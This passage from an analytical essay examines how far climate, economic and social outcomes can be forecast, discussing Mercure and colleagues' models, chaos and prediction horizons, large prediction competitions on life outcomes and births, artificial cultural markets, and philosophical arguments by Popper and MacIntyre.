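Mercure and colleagues want this kind of calculation to begin earlier, with people's response to policy. They are answering the scenario builders, and cite a 2011 paper by van Vuuren and others as an example of the view that serious research can offer only exploratory scenarios. They argue that researchers can improve their forecasts, though only within "the bounds of finite predictability". Governments often adopt policies without knowing much about how well they will work and evaluate them afterwards, but Mercure and colleagues argue that with climate change there isn't time to wait for the evaluation.

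A common objection is that people have free will. Mercure and colleagues accept that nobody can predict what one person will do, but say that individual actions almost always stay within known limits, so large groups have statistics that researchers can model. Economists often use a **logit model** for this. Suppose that people choose between an electric car and a petrol car, and that each buyer has a slightly different idea of what the two will cost, including inconvenience and other costs that don't involve money. The share who buy the electric car is

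share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*s*))

where *d* is how much cheaper the electric car seems on average, and *s* measures how widely buyers' perceptions differ. If the electric car seems $2,000 cheaper and *s* is $1,000, then 88% of buyers choose it. If perceptions vary more and *s* is $4,000, only 62% do. Physicists use a formula of the same form to calculate how many molecules have a given energy, without following any single molecule.

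If a million buyers decided independently, chance would hardly ever move the 88% by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But they don't, and Mercure and colleagues criticise conventional economic models for assuming that they do. They report that the prices people pay for cars in Britain closely follow the distribution of incomes, and that people seem to buy whatever is common among those around them. When buyers copy one another, their individual differences no longer cancel out, and a fashion can move the whole market in one direction.

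Mercure and colleagues therefore combine the logit model with a model of how technologies spread. Each new user makes others more likely to adopt, much as an infection spreads, until few people remain who haven't adopted. The result is an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, the share *x* grows at the rate *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is the initial growth rate. The following invented example starts with 1% of the market and compares two values of *r*:

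| Years from now | Share if *r* is 20% a year | Share if *r* is 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% |
| 30 | 80% | 99% |
| 40 | 97% | Over 99% |

A forecaster who knows only that *r* lies between 20% and 30% can say very little about the share in twenty years, but quite a lot about the share in forty. Forecast errors usually grow with time instead. Mercure and colleagues expect errors in such models generally to grow exponentially, but they allow that some systems tend towards particular states, which would limit the growth. The forecast for year 40 is reliable only if nothing better than the electric car comes along in the meantime.

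Analysts often feed a single path for economic output into a climate calculation and get a 95% range for warming. Mercure and colleagues object that economies, like the climate, contain feedbacks that amplify small differences, so it is inconsistent to treat economic output as certain and the climate as uncertain. This seems right, whether or not their own models are any good. A warming range that leaves out economic uncertainty is sound as a projection but too narrow if readers take it for a forecast.

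Including the economic uncertainty takes a great deal of computing. A model with ten uncertain parameters, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations, and large climate models run on some of the world's most powerful computers. Researchers therefore use **emulators**, which are fast statistical approximations of large models. To build one, they run the large model a limited number of times and fit a simpler formula to the results. The formula then estimates what the large model would produce for other inputs.

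Emulators can also form a chain, in which the whole spread of results from one becomes the input to the next. Passing on only the middle value can give the wrong answer. For example, if warming is equally likely to be 2 or 4 °C and damage rises with the square of warming, the average damage is (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10 units, but the damage at the average warming of 3 °C is 9.

### The electricity example

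Mercure and colleagues demonstrate such a chain with the world's electricity supply. Their economic model covers 21 regions and tracks how competing generating technologies spread. In the baseline, emissions from electricity rise by 318% from their 1990 level. With a combination of carbon prices, subsidies, guaranteed prices for renewable power and regulations, emissions fall to 90% below the 1990 level.

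They then pass each emissions path to an emulator of the carbon cycle, which gives a 95% range for greenhouse gas concentrations. A second emulator, of a climate model, turns that range into a wider one for warming. They find that even if emissions from electricity were cut by 90%, the chance of warming by more than 2 °C would still be above 50%, so other sectors such as transport would have to cut their emissions too.

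This result is useful, but the example does not do what Mercure and colleagues argue is needed. Its ranges begin only with the carbon cycle, and both emissions paths are single lines, just like the lines for economic output that they criticise. The example shows that uncertainty can pass from one physical model to another, which climate scientists already knew. Mercure and colleagues say that statistical analysis could produce ranges for the economic model too, but they do not produce them here.

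Besides wars and elections, Mercure and colleagues exclude natural disasters and "strategic political choices" from their method. They compare this to weather forecasters leaving out volcanic eruptions. Climate projections don't normally include the uncertainty from future eruptions either. But the largest eruptions of the past few centuries cooled the planet only temporarily, while a newly elected government can build power stations that run for forty years. Excluding political choices therefore leaves out a much larger share of the uncertainty about emissions in 2100 than excluding eruptions does for temperature.

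### Do social models pass the same tests?

Climate scientists can check the relationships in their models against the past. Chen and colleagues report that earlier projections of global temperature broadly agree with what happened, especially when corrected for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The correction makes sense because physical laws don't change. If a model responded correctly to the greenhouse gases of the 1990s, that is evidence that it will respond correctly to those of the 2050s.

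Economists can run the same kind of check by giving a model the policies that governments adopted and comparing its results with what happened. But a good match is weaker evidence about the future, because the relationships the model relies on may change. Mercure and colleagues use the cars people now buy to estimate how buyers respond to taxes, and admit that this leaves out attitudes and culture. Buyers may respond very differently to a fuel tax once half their neighbours drive electric cars.

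Even a temperature forecast can have this problem if it includes human behaviour. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* fits a statistical model to data on greenhouse gases, temperature and other influences on the climate from 1850 to 2023, then extends it to 2050. Without any assumption about future emissions, its temperature forecast closely follows the one for a high-emissions scenario with no climate policy. Greenhouse gas concentrations rose over the period, so the data contain no example of people bringing them down. The forecast in effect assumes that people will go on behaving as they did, and its probability range reflects past fluctuations around that behaviour.

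A range can also be too narrow because the model leaves something out. Varying a model's parameters shows how its results change if its equations are right, but doesn't account for missing equations. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that experts tend to underestimate this structural uncertainty. For example, a model of the cost of climate policy might assume full employment, which rules out any gain from the policy. An analyst could run it with 10,000 different sets of parameters, find a loss every time, and call a loss virtually certain, even though the assumption guaranteed that result.

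Mercure and colleagues' own model does not assume full employment, and in the electricity example it shows a gain. Investment in new power stations creates roughly as many jobs as higher electricity prices destroy. The gain comes partly from using fuel tax revenue to reduce income tax. In the United States and Europe it fades in later years, as investment falls while electricity stays expensive. Mercure and colleagues conclude that the economic results of such studies are "entirely dependent on model architecture". They also say that no large model yet included the financial sector in detail, although they hold that sector responsible for many booms and crises. A probability range from their model would therefore leave out banking crises, just as a full-employment model leaves out gains, because the model's structure excludes them.

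Under the IPCC's rules, the effect of climate policy on economic output would not qualify for a likelihood, because models disagree about whether it is positive or negative. Authors should instead describe the conditions that would produce a gain and those that would produce a loss, which is close to writing scenarios.

Climate scientists do much the same when their models lack a mechanism. Nobody knows how quickly parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, and Chen and colleagues describe long-term sea-level rise as a case of deep uncertainty. The IPCC explores the worst possibilities with "storylines", physically consistent accounts of how events might unfold, because its usual likelihood language cannot express deep uncertainty. Climate science therefore uses probabilities for some quantities, such as climate sensitivity, and storylines for others, such as ice-sheet collapse, so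 social scientists cannot simply copy one method from it. World emissions in 2100 are more like the quantities that call for storylines.

Agreement between models does not solve the problem either. All the models that the IPCC selected for its fifth assessment showed economic losses from climate policy, according to Mercure and colleagues. If the models share the assumption that produces the losses, twenty of them provide little more evidence than one. Chen and colleagues warn that climate models are also not entirely independent and that their spread does not necessarily cover the full uncertainty. But climate scientists can check their models' shared assumptions against physics and the temperature record, as they did when they narrowed the range for climate sensitivity.

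### Attempts to add ranges since 2025

Emulators now exist for **integrated assessment models**, the computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and climate and produce most emissions scenarios. For *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained machine-learning emulators on the scenario database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment. The emulators use 42 inputs to estimate energy use and emissions for 15 families of models, and the best version reproduces 98.5% of the variation in the original models' results. An analyst could now try thousands of sets of inputs quickly, which removes much of the computing time that stood in the way of Mercure and colleagues' chain. But the 98.5% measures only how closely the emulator matches the original models, so it would be just as high if all 15 families were wrong about the world.

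Economic models can be hard to emulate. Another emulator represents each model by a curve that relates the carbon price to the cut in emissions, with limits on how quickly the cuts can accelerate. *Extending Integrated Assessment Model scenarios until 2150 using an emulation Framework* (2025) used it but left out two models that it reproduced poorly. *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026) extends emissions from a third model to 2300. Few scenarios from that model were available, so the study had to use the same ones to build the emulator and to test it. This makes the main test fairly easy, because an emulator does better on cases that were used to build it. The study added a further test with scenarios in which temperature temporarily overshoots its target.

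*MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents an emulator of a simple climate model, whose temperature ranges cover uncertainty about emissions as well as about the climate. The emissions uncertainty is only about how much the world emits in the starting year, including the possibility that official figures are systematically too low. The user still chooses an SSP scenario for the path after that. The range therefore reflects the effect of errors in today's emissions data, but not how likely people are to follow the scenario.

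*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) deals more directly with missing mechanisms. The researchers split climate-economy models into four parts, covering society, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They then combine parts from different models into new ones and vary the parameters within each. One simple climate model alone has 93,995 sets of parameters. On the economic side, they vary how steeply costs rise as emissions fall and how quickly clean technology gets cheaper. They call uncertainty about model structure "deep" and uncertainty about parameters "shallow".

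This is more honest than giving one range from one model, because readers can see how far the answer depends on the model's structure. It still covers only the structures that somebody has built. The climate part also has a firmer basis than the economic part, because researchers can discard sets of parameters that fail to reproduce the observed climate. The past cost of solar panels is a much weaker guide to their cost in 2080.

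### If the policy is taken as given

Mercure and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are not forecasting. They note that climate scientists now prefer to call their results "projections", and they accept that their own results also depend on outside assumptions. But they say the choice of word does not affect their "fundamental conclusion". On this view, a statement such as "with this carbon tax, emissions will probably fall by 20% to 40%" is as legitimate as a projected range of warming for a given emissions path.

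That reply settles a good part of the dispute, because Van Vuuren and Riahi, who defend scenarios, also suggested assuming a policy and then estimating probabilities for everything else. Both sides can therefore accept probability ranges for how people respond to a stated policy, at least where the evidence is good enough. There is plenty of recent data for estimating a range for electric car sales over the next ten years, but a range for economic output in 2100 depends on relationships that may not last that long.

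The reply does not help estimate the probability of the policy itself, which Mercure and colleagues exclude along with other strategic political choices. They offer to supply P(outcome given policy), but the law of total probability also requires P(policy), which would have to come from someone else. Holding the policy fixed is also a strong assumption. Their electricity example assumes that investors can make a profit, for instance because governments keep credible policies in place for as long as the investments need them. A real government might drop the policy after one unpopular rise in electricity bills, and the size of that rise is one of the model's outputs.

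Only some users of a forecast need to know how likely each policy is. A government deciding on a carbon tax can compare the range of outcomes with and without the tax. It doesn't need the probability that it will introduce the tax, because that is its own decision. But a port authority planning a sea wall can't choose the world's policies. If it has one warming range for strict policies and another for weak ones, it still has two possible wall heights and no probabilities for choosing between them.

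## How far ahead can human-driven systems be predicted?

A forecaster who takes the world's policies as given must still choose how many years ahead to forecast. Mercure and colleagues promised forecasts only within the limits of finite predictability, which means that people can predict a system only for a limited time. The **prediction horizon** is the time after which the forecast error exceeds a tolerance the user has chosen. It depends mostly on how errors grow, which differs greatly between systems.

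### Errors that multiply

A system is **chaotic** if small differences between two starting points grow exponentially, even though fixed rules determine every step. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard example, the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Two sequences that start at 0.300 and 0.301 stay within 0.01 of each other for four steps, but by the eighth step they have reached 0.45 and 0.72.

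The horizon of a chaotic system follows from the growth of the error. Call the initial error *δ* and its growth rate *λ*. After *t* years the error is *δ*e^(*λt*). At the horizon *T* it equals the largest error that the user will tolerate, *Δ*:

*Δ* = *δ*e^(*λT*), so *T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Suppose that errors in an economic forecast grow exponentially at a rate of 0.1 a year, that today's figures are accurate to 1%, and that the user can accept an error of 20%. The forecast stays within that limit for 10 × ln 20, or about 30 years. Each halving of the initial error, such as from 1% to 0.5%, adds only 10 × ln 2, or about 7 years. Forecasting 80 years ahead would require initial figures accurate to 0.007%, and no statistical office measures an economy that accurately.

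Mathematicians call *λ* the Lyapunov exponent and 1/*λ* the Lyapunov time, which is 10 years in this example. Angelidis and colleagues report that, by convention, meaningful predictions cannot go beyond two or three Lyapunov times. They trace the idea of a prediction horizon to James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for misleading the educated public about how far Newton's laws make the future predictable.

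The formula optimistically assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect and only the starting figures are slightly wrong. It also holds only while the error is small compared with the system's normal range. The growth rate of 0.1 is invented. To measure the real rate, researchers would need to watch two nearly identical societies drift apart, but as *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* points out, there is only one human history.

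Not all complicated systems behave this way. In a system that repeats a cycle, a small error in the estimated length of the cycle causes a forecast error that grows only in proportion to time. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, prove a related result for neural networks trained to forecast. As the forecast gets longer, the effect of small changes in the network's parameters grows exponentially if the system is chaotic, but only in proportion to the forecast's length if it is cyclical.

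### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Forecasters can still give useful probabilities beyond the horizon. Nobody can work out the hundredth number in the logistic map from a starting value known to three decimal places. But over a long run, a third of the numbers fall below 0.25, so the hundredth has a one-in-three chance of being below 0.25.

In 1975 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. In the first, a forecaster uses the present state of a system to work out its future state, as in a weather forecast for Thursday. In the second, the forecaster works out how the system's statistics respond to a changed condition. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will on average be warmer than January because the sun is higher. Projections of global warming are of the second kind, with greenhouse gases as the changed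 condition.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the subject, calls the two "initial-value" and "forced" predictability. It describes a study of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow swing in Pacific sea temperatures. Researchers could predict the swing about 7.3 years ahead in simulations of the past climate, but only 2.3 years ahead under a scenario of very high emissions. So greenhouse gases produce a predictable rise in average temperature but make one of the fluctuations around it harder to predict.

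Mercure and colleagues hope to make predictions of the second kind, such as how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions, without having to trace every future boom and recession. But they lack two things that help climate scientists. First, the height of the sun does not depend on the weather, whereas governments set carbon taxes partly in response to fuel prices and unemployment, and the taxes then affect both. Second, a society's statistics need to be stable enough to measure before anyone can say how they respond to a change. The logistic map keeps returning to the same range of numbers, but an economy that grows and adopts new technology never returns to the state it was in in 1950.

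### Random shocks and structural breaks

Errors can also come from events that have yet to happen, such as harvest failures, strikes and inventions. The simplest model of these is a **random walk**, in which a new shock moves the quantity up or down each year and the effect never fades. If the shocks are independent and each has a standard deviation of *σ*, their variances add up to *tσ*² after *t* years. The typical error is then *σ*√*t*, so forecasting four times as far ahead doubles it.

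The following invented example compares chaos with two other sources of error in a forecast of economic output:

| Source of error | After 10 years | After 40 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos: 1% initial error, growing at 0.1 a year | 3% | 55% | Formula no longer applies |
| Random walk: typical shock of 2% a year | 6% | 13% | 18% |
| Average growth rate wrong by 0.5 points a year | 5% | 22% | 49% |

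With a tolerance of 20%, the random walk has a horizon of (20/2)² = 100 years. If the shocks were half as large, the horizon would be 400 years. That gain of 300 years compares with only 7 years from halving the initial error in a chaotic system. But a forecaster can't make future shocks smaller, while more careful measurement can halve an initial error.

The last row matters most for forecasts of 2100. In the first decade, an error in the average growth rate adds slightly less to the forecast error than the shocks do, but after 80 years it adds almost three times as much. A forecaster who allows for past fluctuations but treats the long-run growth rate as known will publish a range that is much too narrow.

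A **structural break** is a lasting change in the relations that a model was fitted to. Unlike the other two, it has no formula, because a forecaster would need to know how often breaks occur and how large they are. A century of data may contain only two or three breaks, so an average based on them is close to a guess.

It is hard to tell from the data which model fits an economy. In 1982 the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined fourteen long American series, including output, wages and prices, and found that nearly all looked like random walks. In 1989 Pierre Perron reanalysed the series, allowing for a single break at the crash of 1929, and found that most appeared to return to a steady trend after ordinary shocks.

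These two readings of the same data lead to very different forecasts for 2100. The range of likely outcomes keeps widening with the square root of time in a random walk, but around a steady trend it hardly widens until the next break. A record with only one break gives almost no evidence of when the next will come. Most long economic series probably contain both lasting shocks and occasional breaks. They may also contain some chaos, but the records are too short and noisy to show it clearly.

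### Why population is easier to forecast

Births add about 1.6% to the world's population each year and deaths remove about 0.8%, so next year's total can't differ much from this year's. Knowing people's ages makes forecasting easier still. Everyone who will be 50 in 2070 is already alive, and death rates for children and young adults are low and change slowly, so forecasters can estimate much of the future population from the people alive today.

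This advantage wears off after a generation. Most of the people who will be alive in 2100 have not been born yet, and neither have many of their parents. Small differences in fertility also compound. If women in one country have 1.8 children on average and women in another have 1.6, then by the third generation births in the second country are 30% lower than in the first, relative to where each started.

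Part of the accuracy of population forecasts is also automatic, because much of the future total already exists when the forecast is made. Xu and colleagues describe a test of this effect with the h-index, which measures a scientist's publications and citations and can never fall. Forecasters had predicted it with an *R*² of more than 0.75. ***R*²** is the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always giving the average. When researchers replaced the index's real growth with random growth, the forecasts did about as well, because most of a scientist's future score was already present at the start. When they tried to predict only the increase, the accuracy fell sharply.

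Population is a running total of the same sort, although it can fall. So is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Annual emissions are harder to forecast than that amount because they are not a running total, but power stations and buildings last for decades, which slows changes in emissions.

Share prices have much less inertia. If traders knew a share would be worth twice as much next year, they would buy it now and the price would rise at once, so prices change mostly in response to news. Elections have thresholds, so one voter in a hundred changing sides can replace a government, and the new government may cancel a climate policy that affects everyone. Small random differences do not average out in a system with thresholds as they do among millions of births and deaths.

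### Limits of the system and limits of the data

When a forecast fails, either the system is unpredictable or the forecaster lacked the right data or method. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) use a simple model to distinguish these causes. They divide success into "skill", meaning any stable quality of the thing in question, and "luck", meaning randomness unrelated to that quality. If luck accounts for 40% of the variation in success, even a forecaster who measures skill perfectly gets an *R*² of only 0.6. Someone who scores 0.45 could then improve by 0.15 at most, but couldn't work out that limit from the score alone.

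Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a message. They had an exceptional amount of data, including how well identical content had done before, but their best model explained less than half the variation. They then simulated messages spreading through an artificial network, where they knew everything. Much better predictions were possible there, but only if the messages were similar in quality and the forecaster knew that quality almost exactly. A small error in judging quality considerably lowered the best accuracy possible. This suggests that Twitter itself is hard to predict, although the simulation was only a simplified version of it.

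The forecasts in an earlier study were well calibrated but not sharp. They explained only about a third of the variation between individual messages, but their averages matched the average outcomes almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98).

Competitions test how well many forecasters can predict from the same data. The best known in social science is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. According to Xu and colleagues, 160 teams used data from a study of more than 4,000 American families, covering a child's birth to age 9, to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, material hardship, eviction, and a parent's job loss and job training. The best *R*² was 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and no more than 0.06 for the other four. The winning models did only slightly better than a regression with four variables.

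A competition can establish a minimum for how predictable something is, but not a maximum, because a better method or a question the survey didn't ask might change the result. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data* (2024) lists the explanations people offered for the low scores. Theories of child development might be wrong or incomplete, the outcomes might be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families might be too few for machine learning. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, adds that a great deal can happen to a family in the six years between the last data and the outcomes.

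*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports follow-up interviews with 40 of the families. An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), reports 114 interviews with 73 people, which the researchers used to look for two types of error. Learning error arises when researchers fail to find a pattern that the data contain. Irreducible error remains even if they use the data perfectly. Which errors are irreducible depends on what the survey asked. If a relative's illness affected a teenager's grades and nobody asked about it, the error is irreducible for that dataset, although a longer questionnaire could have reduced it.

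### Larger tests in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested some of the rival explanations. One, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), returned to the Fragile Families data but predicted 484 outcomes instead of six, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

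A few outcomes were much more predictable. The *R*² was 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height, and 0.53 for household income. All of these change slowly or depend on things the survey had already measured. Complex models rarely helped, and for the median outcome they improved *R*² by only 0.01 over a model with a single variable. These results make it unlikely that the original six outcomes were a bad choice. They don't rule out that better data or newer methods could improve the predictions, and Cantrell and colleagues say some recent types of model remain untested on this survey.

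Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, addressed the objection about sample size. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The first stage used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. In the second, selected teams used official records of income, education, housing and family networks for everyone in that age group, nearly 6 million people.

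Each model received an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines two measures: the share of people who had a child that the model identified, and the share of people it identified who did have a child. For the best model based on official records, these shares were 64% and 55%, giving a score of 0.59. The best survey model scored 0.76. People who had a child made up a larger share of the survey, which raised its model's score, but after an adjustment for this, the survey model still did no worse than the one based on official records.

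Newer methods did slightly worse than a conventional method based on decision trees. One team rewrote people's life histories as ordinary text and trained a large language model on them, and another used a transformer, the type of neural network behind such models. Both scored 0.57. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people made little difference. A model that used only people's stated plans, from a survey question on whether and when they wanted a child, did better, scoring 0.64.

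Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect forecaster could do. They simulated people who never changed their plans and always acted on them, so the only uncertainty left was biological: when conception occurred, whether a pregnancy was lost, and whether contraception failed. Even for a forecaster who knew those plans completely, the best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

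This simulation can separate chance from poor data, which the competition alone could not do. If its range is right, biological luck accounts for between a quarter and nearly three-fifths of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The rest could come from missing data, poor methods or kinds of luck the simulation leaves out, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. But medical or genetic data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance.

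Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013), in *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science*, dispute that people are hard to predict. They blame poor results on forecasters who use models designed to explain events and who look at the wrong features of social life. One well-chosen feature, the question about people's plans, improved predictions more than millions of extra records did, which gives them some support. But bad technique can't be the whole explanation, because Cantrell's and Sivak's teams built their models to predict and tried a great many features.

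### The same songs in parallel worlds

To show that a system itself is unpredictable, researchers would ideally rerun history from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came close in 2006 with an artificial music market. *Of Songs and Men* reports that 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The others were divided among 16 "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with no downloads, and eight displayed the download counts more prominently than the other eight.

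*Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reports that the same song could be a hit in one world and a failure in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. The more prominent the download counts, the more unequal and unpredictable success became. Because every world had the same songs, a forecaster could not have used information about the songs to predict which world would favour which one.

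**Path dependence** means that the outcome depends on the order of early events, even minor ones. Suppose a jar contains one red and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls soon settles down. Before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, but after the first few dozen draws an observer can forecast the final share quite well. Xu and colleagues report something similar on four websites, where the time an item took to reach its first five users was enough on its own to predict with over 70% accuracy whether it would become popular.

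An energy technology with a small early lead may attract investment, become cheaper and extend its lead. If so, forecasters can say a good deal about technologies that are already spreading, but much less about which of several new ones will dominate in 2100.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews several later experiments that complicate the original result. One found that an item's position on the page mattered twice as much as information about other people's choices, and another found no effect of social influence at all. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that a market becomes predictable if it lists songs by quality instead of popularity, because social influence then helps the best songs win. So the unpredictability comes from the rules of a particular market. Governments and companies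 can change such rules, which could make a society easier or harder to forecast.

The same design has produced similar results in politics. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Macy and others, in which 4,581 Americans gave their views on 20 new issues, such as genetic privacy. Some could see how earlier members of their own party had answered. In those worlds the parties divided more sharply, but which party took which side often differed from one world to another. The first ten people's answers predicted the final result better than the parties' underlying preferences did. The parties had no settled position on these issues, so the experiment is weak evidence about a dispute as old as the one over carbon taxes.

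### A ceiling of 93%

Some studies give a far more optimistic impression. Song and colleagues used mobile phone records to calculate how well anyone could predict a person's next location, and got a ceiling of about 93%. Their method starts with **entropy**, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that someone who knows a person's past movements would have to ask, on average, to find out where the person goes next. An inequality from information theory then gives the highest possible accuracy, *Π*. For an entropy *S* and *N* places it is the solution of

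*S* = −*Π* log₂ *Π* − (1 − *Π*) log₂(1 − *Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1)

For example, someone with ten regular places and an entropy of one question has a ceiling of about 86%.

Forecasters can get close to such ceilings. Xu and colleagues report on a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, most of whom had ceilings between 85% and 90%. A model that used only each person's present location achieved about 93% of what was possible. *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life* reports a predictability of 0.78 for the best of four methods applied to smartphone data. In Haiti, the ceiling stayed near 80% even after the 2010 earthquake, because people fled to places where they had spent earlier holidays.

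But these figures concern the next few hours or days, when most people are at home, at work or travelling between them. The ceiling drops when researchers record locations more precisely or more often. It also applies only to forecasts based solely on a person's own past movements, since adding the movements of friends improves the predictions. An entropy ceiling therefore depends on the type of record and its level of detail, and a ceiling for the next few days does not show how well anyone can predict where people will live in 2060.

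### From single lives to whole countries

Predictions can be more accurate for countries than for individuals because individual luck largely cancels out across millions of people, as it would among car buyers who chose independently. Cantrell and colleagues found a weak version of the same effect within single lives. Their predictions had a median *R*² of 0.06 for outcomes that combined several survey answers, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

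Helbing (2011), in *FuturICT*, argues that most of a society's complexity probably lies at the level of individuals, and that only a few variables may matter for the whole. But Helbing also warns that closely connected systems have more extreme events, which can affect the entire system. For example, a housing crisis that made millions of Dutch couples postpone having children would lower births no matter how many people the researchers counted.

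Research on economic growth suggests that predictability also differs between countries. Xu and colleagues describe a method that places each country on a chart by income and "fitness", a measure of how many products it exports and how difficult they are to make. To forecast a country's growth, researchers find countries that were once at the same point on the chart and see where they went next. In one region, which includes most rich countries and some fast-growing poorer ones, countries that start from the same point follow similar paths. In another, which includes many exporters of raw materials, they end up far apart, so past cases do not help to forecast growth.

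Tacchella and colleagues tested a version of this on 169 countries, and their average error was about 25% smaller than that of the International Monetary Fund's official forecasts. Knowing which countries are predictable also lets a forecaster give narrow ranges for those countries and wide ones for the rest. But the test covered five-year periods, and by 2100 a country could have moved from the predictable region to the unpredictable one and back.

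## Do people's reactions and new knowledge rule out social forecasts?

The limits on prediction described so far would exist even if forecasters kept their results secret. Some philosophers and economists think social forecasting also fails in principle, because the future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet and because people change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. If these objections were entirely correct, even unlimited data could not give a useful probability for emissions in 2100.

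### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper set out a short argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found laws of history. A blog post on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, outlines it in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
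3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. "Historicism", the search for such a theory, therefore fails.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and in 1982 he published a longer argument that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

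This is convincing about the content of discoveries. But researchers often know the question long before the answer. A company starting a drug trial can use earlier trials to estimate that the drug has, say, a 30% chance of working. The difficulty is with ideas that nobody has had yet, because a forecaster can't give a probability to something no one can describe.

Forecasters of economic growth don't need to describe the new knowledge that will contribute to it. An economist in 1957 who had never imagined the internet could still have used growth in output over the previous century to give a range for the next fifty years. Some energy modellers similarly project costs without knowing which improvements engineers will find. They use Wright's law, which relates the cost of a technology to how much of it people have already built. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, three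 doublings reduce it to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting level. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) mentions the law as a way to reduce experts' bias about future costs.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends provides a better objection to such forecasts. A scientific law holds everywhere, while a trend depends on conditions that may change, so he thought no prediction could rest on a trend alone. Steady growth and falling costs are trends, so they could change. This is essentially the problem of structural breaks, and it gives forecasters a reason to widen their ranges. It would justify giving no range at all only if we could learn nothing from the past about how often trends break or how much growth can change.

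Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, took up Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) and listed four sources of unpredictability. The first is radically new ideas. Anybody who predicted the invention of the wheel would have had to explain what a wheel was, and would thereby have invented it. The second is that people can't predict their own decisions. The third is that opponents try to predict each other while hiding their own plans, and the fourth is that trivial accidents, such as a general catching a cold, can change the course of events.

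MacIntyre accepted that some of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, for instance, and catch more colds in winter. His point about decisions applies mainly to the person deciding. A cabinet that hasn't chosen its climate policy can't predict its own choice, but outsiders can estimate it from what similar governments have done.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a prediction. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) rejects three other arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, including one based on chaos. Lohse expects social scientists to predict only roughly how a system will develop, and with a certain probability. In *Towards a Living Earth Simulator*, Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues (2013) give up on long-term forecasting, writing that people can't predict the result of the game because "we keep changing the rules". They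 still want to establish which courses of events are likely or improbable, without saying exactly when anything will happen.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term **self-fulfilling prophecy** in 1948. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A prophecy can also defeat itself. Merton had earlier suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers encouraged them to form unions, which helped to prevent it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of recent research, gives a more everyday example, in which so many drivers take the route forecast to be fastest that it becomes congested.

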